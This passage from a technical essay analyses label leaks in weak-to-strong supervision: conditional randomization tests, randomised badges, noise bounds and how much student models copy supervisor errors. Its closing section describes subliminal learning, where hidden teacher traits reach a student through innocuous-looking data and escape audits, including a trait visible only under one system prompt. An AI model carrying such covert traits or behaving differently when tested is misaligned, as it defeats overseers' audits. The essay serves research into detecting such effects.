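Without a leak, the code and trace carry no information about the badge once the severity is fixed, so the real badges are one more draw from the same distribution. The real data are then equally likely to take any place in the ranking of 1,000 data sets, and they land in the top 50 at most 5% of the time. This is true for any sample size and any measure, even a bad classifier, and whether $Z$ is a continuous number or a long text.

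Shah and Peters's theorem doesn't apply here because their construction changes the odds of a badge at each exact severity, and the team knows those odds. Sutherland notes that tests that use these odds can detect any fixed leak given enough data, as can the exact kernel test by He and colleagues.

Berrett, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders*, shuffle the existing badges instead of drawing new ones. Their test picks each shuffle with a probability proportional to how likely the resulting badges would be under the known odds. Suppose two reports have severities 2 and 8, where the chances of a badge are 35% and 65%, and there is one badge between them. The badge goes to the more severe report with probability

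$$\frac{0.65 \times 0.65}{0.65 \times 0.65 + 0.35 \times 0.35} \approx 78\%.$$

### When the assumed odds are wrong

Berrett and colleagues prove that for both tests, if there is no leak,

$$\Pr(\text{alarm}) \le \alpha + \mathbb{E}\big[d_{\mathrm{TV}}\big],$$

where $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance between the true and assumed distributions of all $n$ badges together, given the values of $Z$. The team has to choose the odds and the measure of dependence without looking at the badges and code in the test data.

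Small errors add up because the distance covers the whole sample. Suppose 80% of reporters have badges at every severity, but the team assumes 79%. With 1,000 reports, the distance is about 0.30, so the bound allows a false-alarm rate of up to 35%. A test that counted badges would raise a false alarm about 18% of the time. A test that compared the badge shares of the two coding styles would hardly be affected, because the error is the same for both. Berrett and colleagues prove that, for redrawn badges, the bound is nearly exact for the worst combination of measure and level. In *Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models*, Reyero-Lobo, Meziu and colleagues (2026) consider such worst-case bounds too pessimistic for the measures people use in practice.

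Shuffling keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5% even if the assumed odds of a badge are wrong by the same factor at every severity. If the true odds are 1.5 times the assumed odds, for example, the extra factor cancels when the test compares shuffles. With redrawing, the same error can push the false-alarm rate above 5%.

A team that estimates the badge shares needs a mean squared error that shrinks faster than $1/n$ for the bound to shrink to zero. With 10,000 reports, the typical error must be well below one percentage point. The generalised covariance measure needs two regressions, but at that sample size each can have a typical error of nearly ten percentage points.

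Berrett and colleagues suggest estimating the odds from a large separate data set that includes $X$ and $Z$ but not the third variable. If the odds follow a formula with $k$ unknown parameters, this data set has to be much larger than $nk$, where $n$ is the number of test reports. With 20 parameters and 1,000 test reports, the team would need far more than 20,000 extra reports. Such data are plentiful in genetics, where $Z$ is the rest of a person's genome. The extra bug reports wouldn't need any code, but they would need the true severity, which is the hardest part to obtain.

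Natural cues also rarely have known odds. People earn badges through years of posts, votes and decisions by moderators, under rules that may have changed several times. Zhang, Chen and Leng (2026), in *CRT*, give similar reasons for genomics and the social sciences, including too many conditioning variables and too little knowledge of the subject. In a simulation, they estimated the odds using data from a somewhat different population than the test data. Five existing tests then raised false alarms between 6.7% and 22.9% of the time at a nominal 5% level. A version of the shuffling test had the highest rate, despite its advantage in theory. Their own method had a rate of 4.4%, but it assumes that a linear model with few relevant variables predicts the cue.

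### Assigning badges by coin flip

The team can avoid estimating the odds by setting them itself. It saves the student's view of each report, then flips a fair coin to decide whether the reviewer sees a badge next to that report. Since the coin ignores both the code and the truth,

$$\Pr(\text{badge} \mid V, Y) = \tfrac12 = \Pr(\text{badge} \mid Y),$$

which is the definition of conditional independence. This holds for every report and every student, whether the true answer is a yes or no, a severity or a paragraph of text. It is also an instance of the causal Markov condition, which Averin and colleagues describe as the rule that each variable is independent of everything it doesn't affect, once its direct causes are fixed. The coin flip has no causes within the project, and it can't affect a file saved earlier.

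The coin doesn't have to be fair for independence, and its odds can depend on $Z$. But if $Z$ includes more than the true answer, the student's input may still carry information about the badge given the true answer alone. For example, if reports about Python code get badges 70% of the time and other reports get them 30% of the time, a student that sees the code can partly predict the badge.

If a badge carries no information about the truth, a reviewer who relies on nothing else is right only half the time, and the labels are worthless. The method therefore needs a reviewer who also considers the report itself. Suppose that for some kind of code, the reviewer follows the badge on a share $r$ of the reports and judges the rest on their merits, with an error rate of $m$. With a fair coin, the share of wrong labels is

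$$\frac r2 + (1-r)\,m.$$

This is less than one half whenever $m$ is less than one half and the reviewer doesn't always follow the badge. If the reviewer follows the badge on 80% of older-style reports and 10% of others, and $m$ is 5%, the labels are wrong 41% of the time for the older style and 9.5% of the time for the others. The errors still depend on the code because the reviewer's reliance on the badge depends on it, even though the coin makes the badge itself independent of the code. But the majority label is right for both styles.

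An unfair coin doesn't have this advantage. If 80% of reports get a badge, false reports in the older style are mislabeled $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 65\%$ of the time, so a student would learn the wrong answer for them.

When the team wants good labels, hiding the badge from the reviewer too is usually better than assigning it at random. But the team can't remove every cue. The verdict may also depend on who reviews the report, the time of day, and which report came before it. Assigning reports to strict and lenient reviewers at random ensures that the reviewer's strictness is unrelated to the code. Random badges are also useful in experiments on whether a student learns from its supervisor's cues, because the team knows exactly where some of the errors come from.

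Social scientists already use this design to study human judgment. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (Ham, Imai and Janson, 2022) reanalysed an experiment in which 1,396 Americans repeatedly chose between two fictional immigrants with randomly assigned attributes. The original analysis averaged over the other attributes and found little sign of a penalty for Mexicans. Ham and colleagues redrew the countries of origin according to the experiment's rules, used a machine-learning model to look for interactions, and found that respondents did treat Mexican and European immigrants differently. A team could use the same test to find out whether random badges influence its reviewer at all.

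The coin randomises only the cues that the team assigns. If the reviewer recognises a reporter's name, that person's real reputation can still affect the verdict. Misleading evidence in the report itself, such as a confident tone, isn't randomised, and the student may see it too.

### Keeping the badge out of the view

The guarantee also fails if information about the badge reaches the student after the coin flip. Suppose the bug tracker adds a "fast track" tag to 1% of reports, all of which have badges, and the student receives the updated files. The best possible badge guesser would guess correctly for only 51% of reports overall, but for every tagged report. If the reviewer follows the badge on most of the tagged reports, the student can learn to call them all real.

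Logs, timestamps, file names and later edits can leak in the same way. To prevent this, the team can fix the order of the steps:

1. Save the student's view of every report and publish a cryptographic hash of the files. This is a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the files.
2. Draw the badges from a random source that nobody on the team controls.
3. Show the reviewer the reports with their badges and collect the verdicts.
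4. Check the hash, then train the student on the saved files and the verdicts.

The team also has to keep every report. Dropping some based on both trace and badge can link the two, as happened among the reports sent to a specialist, even if the coin is fair and the files never change.

Sometimes a program has to build the view after the badges exist, for instance because it merges several databases. The team can then run the program twice on each report, once with a badge and once without. A badge has only two possible values, so if both runs produce identical files, the output for that report doesn't depend on the badge. Both runs must use the same random numbers, and the program must not be able to look up the badge elsewhere. This check doesn't work for edits by a person who has seen the badge. For real badges, the check shows only that the program doesn't copy them, since the code may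 still reveal who wrote it.

The team can also run the conditional randomization test on the final training files. Because the team set the odds, it knows them exactly, so a significant result would indicate either a fault in the procedure or a rare coincidence. *Conditional Randomization Tests for Behavioral and Neural Time Series* (2023) explains that such tests can stay exact even when the odds depend on a subject's earlier behavior, provided that the experimenter derives the right distribution from the rules.

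If reports arrive continuously, the team can use a test based on betting, which Reyero-Lobo and colleagues analyse. For each report, a model predicts the coding style from the severity and the badge, then predicts it again with the real badge replaced by a freshly drawn one. The team starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1.2 if only the prediction with the real badge is right, or by 0.8 if only the other prediction is right. Without a leak, both outcomes are equally likely, so the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The team can check after every report and raise an alarm as soon as the stake reaches 20. Repeating an ordinary 5% test after every report would eventually produce far more false alarms.

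### Limiting what the view can carry

Coin flips can't make natural evidence independent of the code, but the team can limit how much information the student receives about anything. If the view of each report is only $b$ bits long, it can take at most $2^b$ values, and its mutual information with the cue is at most $b$ bits:

$$I(V;E \mid Z) \le H(V \mid Z) \le b,$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty about the view. Suppose the cue is the reporter's identity and, given $Z$, 10,000 people are equally likely. A view of three bits can raise the chance of guessing the right person from 1 in 10,000 to at most 8 in 10,000. But the limit applies to each report separately, so a student that can link several reports by the same person may learn more. And since a badge is only one bit, a view of even one bit could reveal it completely.

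To limit a leak to less than one bit, the team can add noise. Suppose one yes-or-no field of the view might be a perfect copy of the badge, and the team flips its value with a probability of 45%. If half the reports have badges, even a student that knows exactly how the noise works can do no better than take the field at face value, which is right 55% of the time. The field carries

$$1 + 0.45\log_2 0.45 + 0.55\log_2 0.55 \approx 0.0072 \text{ bits}$$

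about the badge. More training examples can teach the student how the field relates to the badge, but they can't undo the noise in a new report.

Pinsker's inequality, which Berrett and colleagues also use, connects the two figures. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is a measure of how much one distribution differs from another, and by Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half this divergence. If one distribution is the actual joint distribution of view and cue and the other is what it would be if they were independent, the divergence equals the mutual information $I$, measured in nats (one bit is about 0.693 nats). For a fair cue, the distance is exactly the amount by which the best guesser's accuracy exceeds one half. Therefore

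$$\text{accuracy} \le \tfrac12 + \sqrt{I/2}.$$

For 0.0072 bits, or 0.0050 nats, this gives $0.5 + \sqrt{0.0025} = 55\%$. The inequality is almost exact here, but looser for larger leaks.

The same noise also removes useful information. The last column of the table shows the effect on a field that matches the truth 80% of the time before the noise.

| Chance of a flip | Largest leak about a fair cue | Best accuracy in guessing the cue | Limit from Pinsker's inequality | How often the useful field still matches the truth |
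|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.53 bits | 90% | 93% | 74% |
| 20% | 0.28 bits | 80% | 81% | 68% |
| 30% | 0.12 bits | 70% | 70% | 62% |
| 40% | 0.029 bits | 60% | 60% | 56% |
| 45% | 0.0072 bits | 55% | 55% | 53% |

Randomly flipping the field's value 45% of the time shrinks its correlation with any other variable to a tenth of its size, so the student needs about 100 times as many examples to detect it. Noise makes sense for fields such as coding style, which may reveal both who reported the bug and something useful about it. If a field contained only the badge, the team would delete it.

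The limit of 0.0072 bits holds for any yes-or-no cue, however the field relates to it, but it covers only one field. If 64 fields were copies of the badge, each with its own noise, a majority vote among them would be right about 79% of the time. The limits for the 64 fields add up to 0.46 bits, and Pinsker's inequality then caps accuracy at 90%. Views with more fields therefore need more noise in each field. If a person keeps the same badge across many reports, the student can also average out the noise by linking those reports. Reusing one noisy value for all of that person's reports would prevent this.

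### What each guarantee assumes

| Method | What has to be true | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Redrawing or shuffling natural badges | The team knows the odds of a badge at every value of $Z$ | The test may miss a leak |
| Assigning badges by coin flip | The view doesn't change after the flip, and the team keeps every report | Natural evidence may still mislead the reviewer and reach the student |
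| Limiting the view to $b$ bits | The student has no other source of information about the report | A small cue may fit entirely within the limit |
| Adding noise to the view | Each field gets its own noise, and the student never sees the original values | Many fields or linked reports may together reveal the cue |

*Empirically Calibrated Conditional Independence Tests* (2026) observes that tests based on a model of the odds often fail to control false alarms in practice. The other three methods don't need such a model, and the team can check most of their conditions by inspecting its own programs and records. Coin flips leave the student's view intact but don't address natural cues. Size limits and noise also apply to natural cues, but if they let the student learn almost nothing about the reporter from a field, the student will also learn very little about the bug from it.

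## Is it enough that this particular student cannot use the leak?

The student's inability to use the leak is enough for a team that trains one student and never replaces it. The code and trace may carry any amount of information about badges, as long as the student can't predict from them which verdicts are wrong. A team with clean labels can check this directly, but a reassuring result applies only to the predictor the team trained or, at best, to a limited class of predictors.

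### Predicting the reviewer's mistakes

The check has three steps:

1. Collect reports with known true answers, and record the reviewer's verdict on each.
2. Set some of the reports aside. On the rest, train a model at least as capable as the student to predict from the code and trace whether the verdict is wrong. Train one model on the real reports and another on the false ones.
3. Score both models on the reports set aside, and compare them with someone who always guesses the more common outcome.

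The true classes have to stay separate because a lenient reviewer makes most of its mistakes on false reports. A model that only recognized false reports would predict those mistakes well, even without a leak.

The check uses the reviewer's verdict instead of the badge, so the team doesn't need a complete list of cues. The check can catch a reviewer who rejects every report with a long trace, and the difference between gold and bronze badges doesn't affect the result if the reviewer ignores it.

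In the leaky project, where badges mislead 60% of the time for the older style, the best strategy is to predict a wrong verdict for older-style reports and a right one for the others. This is correct for $0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 84\%$ of reports, compared with 80% for always predicting a right verdict. The leak removes the student's entire advantage over the reviewer, even though it improves these predictions by only four percentage points.

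With 10,000 held-out reports, Hoeffding's inequality puts the measured accuracy within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2 \times 10{,}000}} \approx 1.4 \text{ percentage points}$$

of the model's true accuracy, with 95% confidence. This is precise enough to reveal the leak if the team has that many reports from each true class.

A leak in a rare style can fall within the margin, so the team should also look at the reports where the model predicts a mistake. If the model flags 100 reports and all 100 verdicts are wrong, when about 20 would be wrong by chance, the leak is obvious.

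### From one predictor to many

The margin applies to a model that the team fixed before looking at the held-out reports. If that model does no better than guessing on them, it will do no better on new reports. But another model might still predict every mistake, as in the world where a random table links code to badges. The team's model may also have failed because they stopped training too early or used too few clean labels.

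The team can instead choose a limited class of predictors and bound all of them at once. For a class with $K$ members, the margin becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/0.05)}{2n}}.$$

For a million predictors and 10,000 reports, the margin is only 3.0 points. But a network with a billion parameters of 16 bits each has $2^{16{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, and keeping the margin at 1.4 points for all of them would require about 30 trillion clean labels. This count is crude because training would never reach most of those settings, but it shows why such guarantees are practical for simple predictors and not for large networks.

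The team also has to find the best predictor in its class, since the bound guarantees only that each predictor's measured accuracy is close to its true accuracy. For logistic regression, standard software finds the best fit to the data. For a neural network, the team usually can't confirm that training found it.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a class of predictors. Let $M$ be 1 if the verdict is wrong and 0 otherwise, and let $\mathcal{F}$ be the class. Each member $f$ assigns probabilities to the values of $M$, and the class must include predictors that ignore their input. The remaining uncertainty is the smallest average loss that any member can achieve:

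$$H_{\mathcal F}(M \mid V) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal F} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[V](M)\big].$$

The usable information in $V$ is the amount by which access to $V$ lowers this loss. If $\mathcal{F}$ contains every possible predictor, the usable information equals the ordinary mutual information.

*Conditional probing* (2021) adds a baseline that both predictors receive. With the true answer as the baseline, the quantity becomes

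$$I_{\mathcal F}(V \to M \mid Y) = H_{\mathcal F}(M \mid Y) - H_{\mathcal F}(M \mid Y, V),$$

which is what the check estimates if the team scores its models by log loss instead of accuracy. In the leaky project, the loss falls from 0.72 bits without the code to 0.57 bits with it, so a class that can recognize the older style has 0.15 bits of usable information per report.

If every crash trace contained the reporter's badge in encrypted form, the trace would determine the badge, but a student that couldn't break the encryption couldn't use that information. Xu and colleagues point out that computation can therefore create usable information, whereas no processing of $V$ can raise its mutual information with $M$. This is a serious drawback for a team that wants a lasting guarantee, because a limit on usable information may fail when someone adds a preprocessing step, gives the student a new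 tool or replaces it with a stronger model. A limit on the number of bits in the view holds whatever anyone does with the files later.

In return, usable information is possible to bound from above with a finite sample. If the log-probabilities in the class stay between $-B$ and $B$, Xu and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$, the estimate from $n$ examples differs from the truth by at most

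$$4\,\mathfrak{R}_n + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The term $\mathfrak{R}_n$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can fit random noise and typically shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. The bound is loose at realistic sample sizes. If no predictor in the class assigns a probability below 5%, $B$ is about 3. For 10,000 reports and 95% confidence, the second term alone is then 0.16 nats, which is larger than the 0.11-nat leak in the leaky project. Ruling out a leak of that size would take at least 24,000 reports, even for a class with negligible complexity.

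The class of models that the team tests also has to include the student, because a different model may not be an adequate substitute, even if it seems more capable. Xu and colleagues showed this with methods that try to remove a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, from a data set's features. These methods train the features against an adversary, a network that tries to guess the attribute. On three standard data sets, the features hid the attribute from the kind of network used in training but leaked it to other kinds. The safest model to test with is therefore a copy of the student, with the same starting weights and training procedure. The team can train it on growing numbers of clean labels and see whether its accuracy is still rising at the end. A flat curve is only mildly reassuring, because a random table would produce one too.

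### Errors that the student filters out

For some students, we can calculate exactly which errors they pick up. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, study a student that minimizes squared error and learns linearly, meaning that training it on the average of two sets of labels gives the average of the students trained on each set. Examples include linear regression on fixed features, kernel ridge regression and gradient descent that starts from zero and stops after a set number of steps.

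Write $T$ for the learning operator, which turns a labeling rule into the function that the student learns from it. Let $f$ be the true severity as a function of the input, and let $e$ be the reviewer's error, so that the labels are $f + e$. The student's own error is then

$$T(f+e) - f = Te - (f - Tf).$$

The term in brackets is the error the student would make even with perfect labels. The reviewer's error $e$ adds only $Te$, the part that passes through the operator $T$.

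This is easiest to see when $T$ is a projection, meaning that the student learns the best approximation to the labels among the functions it can represent. The student's squared error is then its squared error on clean labels, which is fixed, plus the squared size of $Te$. Li and Cai describe two worlds where the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's is 3 in one world and 6 in the other. The worlds differ only in whether the large errors lie in a direction that the student can represent.

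The student may also filter out the cancelling leak from the regression section, where the reviewer's mean error is +0.4 points for minor bugs in older-style code and −0.4 for serious ones, with the signs reversed for other code. If style and seriousness are each represented as +1 or −1, the error is 0.4 times their product, up to sign. A student that only adds up a separate effect for each feature can't represent a product. Since all four combinations are equally common, its best fit to this error is zero everywhere, so it learns nothing from the leak. If someone adds the product to its list of features, the student will learn the full error.

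For students that aren't projections, the two parts of the error can partly cancel. For example, ridge regression shrinks its predictions, which may offset a reviewer's exaggeration. Li and Cai show that ignoring this interaction can lead to the wrong conclusion about whether the student beats its supervisor.

The supervisor's accuracy alone doesn't determine how much error the student will inherit. If the supervisor's squared error is $R$ and the lowest squared error the student can reach is $A$, the student's squared error can lie anywhere between $A$ and $A + R$, if there are enough directions inside and outside the student's reach.

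### Two worlds with the same unlabeled data

A team might hope to work out which errors pass through by studying the labels and the student closely, without any true answers. Li and Cai rule this out with a small example. Take three independent features $u$, $z$ and $v$, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and a student that can use $u$ and $z$ but not $v$. Two reviewers give the severity scores

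$$g_1 = 2u + z + v, \qquad g_2 = -2u + z - v,$$

measured relative to an average bug. A student of the first reviewer learns $2u + z$, and a student of the second learns $-2u + z$. The true severity is $\tfrac12 u + v$ in one world and $-\tfrac12 u - v$ in the other.

| Squared error | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student of reviewer 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
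| Reviewer 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student of reviewer 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |

In the first world, the team should use reviewer 1's scores directly, because training a student on them makes the result worse. In the second world, the student is better than reviewer 1. But the inputs, scores and trained students are identical in both worlds, so without clean labels, any rule for choosing between the reviewer and the student is wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds.

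The student's best weight on reviewer 1 also differs between the two worlds, at 5/8 in the first and 3/8 in the second. Without clean labels, the safest choice is to weight the reviewers equally, which raises squared error by 0.25 compared with the best weights.

More unlabeled data would not tell the two worlds apart, but a single noiseless clean label would, because every input's true severity has opposite signs in the two worlds.

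The same set of labels is consistent with many divisions into truth and error. Suppose the reviewer calls most older-style reports "not real". Either most of them are false or the reviewer is misjudging them, and studying the code and verdicts cannot show which. Telling the two apart requires clean labels or equivalent knowledge.

The team may not need many clean labels. To decide whether a student will beat its supervisor, the team needs only one average, of the true answer multiplied by the part of the label that the student doesn't absorb. To choose weights for $m$ supervisors, it needs at most $m-1$ such averages, however many features the student has. Li and Cai bound the expected excess squared error by $v^2(m-1)/n$, where $n$ is the number of clean labels and $v^2$ is an upper limit on the mean square of the true answer for any input. With three reviewers, 1,000 clean labels and severities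 from −5 to 5, this is at most $25 \times 2/1{,}000 = 0.05$.

Clean labels drawn at random may still miss rare kinds of reports. If a style makes up one report in 1,000, a random sample of 500 reports has about a 61% chance of containing none, and the team then learns nothing about the reviewer's errors on that style.

The results on learning operators require squared error and settings that don't depend on the labels, so they don't directly cover an ordinary fine-tuned language model. They do cover a language model with frozen internal features and a new linear output layer. Full fine-tuning changes the features themselves, so the model may learn to represent an error that it would have filtered out at the start. Li and Cai extend their analysis to fine-tuning only where a linear approximation is accurate, and all their experiments use synthetic data. The warning from their two-worlds example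 applies more generally, because making the student more complicated doesn't supply the missing information.

### Label errors in real data sets

Researchers studying image classifiers had already tested whether errors in real labels depend on the input. In *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) examined Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing images in 14 classes with many wrong labels. They trained a network on 500,000 of the images and had it predict the noisy labels of the rest.

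They reasoned that if errors depend only on the true class, the image can't help predict the noisy label beyond revealing that class. Even someone who knew the class could do no better than guess its most common noisy label. Using published estimates of how often each class receives each label, they calculated that this person would be wrong at least 38.17% of the time. The network was wrong only 16.05% of the time.

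They report that the probability of this result under class-only noise is below $10^{-21250}$. That calculation assumes the published error rates are exact, which they aren't. A gap of 22 percentage points is too large to come from ordinary sampling error in those rates, but it could be misleading if the images used to measure the rates weren't representative of the full set.

This test needs only the error rates for each class, not the true answer for each report. In the leaky project, it would find the same gap as the direct check, 84% against 80%. But suppose the badge misled only 40% of the time for the older style and 15% elsewhere. The best model would then be right exactly 80% of the time, and the test would find no gap. It can detect only leaks that change the most common verdict for some kind of report. Those are the leaks that damage a student that learns the majority label, so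 missing the others matters less here than it would in a test of independence. The test still depends on training a good predictor.

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, used individual clean labels. They paid three online workers per image to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes. About 18% of the single labels were wrong, compared with 9% of the labels chosen by majority vote of the three workers.

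Wei and colleagues divided the images of each true class into five clusters of similar images and compared the workers' mistakes across clusters. As a control, they generated artificial labels with the same error rates for each class but no dependence on the image. The artificial mistakes looked alike in every cluster, while the human ones differed, with a p-value of $1.8 \times 10^{-36}$. They repeated the comparison ten times with altered copies of the same images, so that p-value probably overstates the evidence, but the pattern was also visible by eye.

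On CIFAR-10, student networks trained in the standard way on the human labels were 4 to 6 percentage points less accurate on clean test images than networks trained on artificial labels with the same error rates. The gap was 9 points when the networks were trained on the worst of the three human labels for each image, 40% of which were wrong. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the gap was about 1 point. One training method designed for noisy labels did slightly better on the human labels for CIFAR-10 than on the artificial ones, so the harm depended on the student's training as well as on the errors.

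The workers saw the same images as the networks, so it is not surprising that blurry or ambiguous images misled them more often. Nobody withheld anything from the student, so these results don't show how much dependence would remain after a team removed the cues behind the mistakes.

### How much students copy

The most direct evidence about a particular student is its own errors. After training, the team can compare its error rate on real reports that the reviewer got wrong with its error rate on those the reviewer got right. In the leaky project, a student that learns the majority label is wrong on 60% of the first group and 10% of the second. Copying isn't always the cause of such a gap, because the student and the reviewer can each get difficult reports wrong independently. A second student trained on clean labels shows how large the gap would be without the reviewer's influence.

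Burns and colleagues measured something similar in their 2023 experiments by counting how often the student and supervisor gave the same answer. Agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which is possible only if the student repeats some of the supervisor's mistakes. For instance, if a supervisor is right 60% of the time and the student agrees with it 75% of the time, the student must repeat at least 15 of every 40 mistakes.

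On ChatGPT's reward-model data, students much stronger than their supervisors often improved at first, then got worse before finishing one pass through the training data. Stopping at the best moment would have closed about 5 percentage points more of the performance gap there and 15 points more on language tasks, but finding that moment requires knowing the correct answers.

Larger students copied fewer mistakes, even though they had more capacity to fit them. Burns and colleagues suggest that the errors of smaller models may be hard for pretrained models to fit when fine-tuning data are limited. They also reduced the copying with a training objective that rewards the student for confident answers, even when those answers contradict the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the typical share of the performance gap recovered on language tasks from about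 25% to nearly 80%.

These findings support the hope that a student can be unable, or at least unlikely, to use a leak, but they may not carry over to human supervisors. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably have detailed internal representations of how people behave, which could make human errors much easier to imitate than a small model's errors.

A more recent experiment shows that a supervisor's mistakes can be quite predictable. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained small networks to predict whether a weak model's answer was correct. The networks reached an AUC between 0.83 and 0.92 on general knowledge, mathematics and chess. AUC is the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5.

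The predictors read the weak model's internal activations, not the student's input, so this result doesn't prove that students can predict their supervisors' errors. Because the weak model and the student receive the same questions, some of the information the predictors used must be available to a sufficiently capable student, but the experiment didn't test whether the actual students could extract it.

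The predictors also weren't run separately within each true class. Suppose half of all reports are real, and take the lenient reviewer who rejects 10% of real reports and accepts 60% of false ones. A predictor that knew only whether each report was real would predict this reviewer's errors with an AUC of 0.77, even with no leak. Part of a high AUC can therefore come from errors that are harmless once the team corrects for their rates.

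Predictable errors can even be an advantage if the team finds them before training. Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept only the answers that their predictor rated most likely to be correct. On general knowledge, students trained on these answers were statistically indistinguishable from students trained on true answers in five of eight comparisons, and better in one. The predictors transferred well between tests with the same format, such as two sets of multiple-choice questions, but got worse when the format changed. An auditor trained on last year's bug reports might likewise fail on a new kind of report.

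### What an auditor can miss

The check assumes that the harm would appear as mistakes on the task itself. Experiments on *subliminal learning* suggest that a student can also pick up something unrelated to the task. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the basic design, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025:

1. Instruct a language model, the teacher, to love cats, and have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
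2. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers.
3. Fine-tune a student on the remaining sequences, without showing it the instruction.
4. Ask the student for its favorite animal.

The student sometimes answers "cat" far more often than before. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes this as one form of covert influence, in which a human reader or a language model judge finds little or no trace of the bias in the training data. An auditor that only reads the data can therefore miss what the student learns from it.

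A conditional independence test would also miss the preference for cats. The instruction to love cats is a hidden cue, like the badge, but it is the same for every example. A constant is independent of everything, so the student's inputs carry no information about it, and the preference reaches the student through the labels instead. A yes-or-no verdict can carry much less information than a list of numbers, each of which can hold almost ten bits. But conditional independence only protects the student from learning where its supervisor errs, and the labels may still teach it other things.

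Researchers disagree about how general subliminal learning is. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that it occurs when teacher and student share a base model, and that it depends on a few positions in the text where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on LoRA, which trains a small add-on to a model's weights instead of all of them. The effect was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and vanished with full fine-tuning. However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports the effect without LoRA, and between models that share neither their starting weights nor their architecture. It used base models without chat training, whereas Nief and colleagues used chat models, so LoRA may have been essential in their setup even though it isn't in general.

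Auditors can do more than read the data. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes methods that look for subliminal signals in a model's average internal response to a data set, and others that pick out the suspicious part of an otherwise harmless data set. The simplest approach is to train a copy of the student on the data and examine how it behaves, which lets the auditor detect the signal's effect without having to recognize the signal itself.

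Even this can fail if the auditor examines the copy under the wrong conditions. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a student on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, with an opening instruction that told the student it was ChatGPT. When they tested the student with the same instruction, up to 98% of its answers mentioned wolves. With the model's usual instruction, which calls it Qwen, about 1% did, so an auditor who tested only with that instruction would have found nothing wrong.
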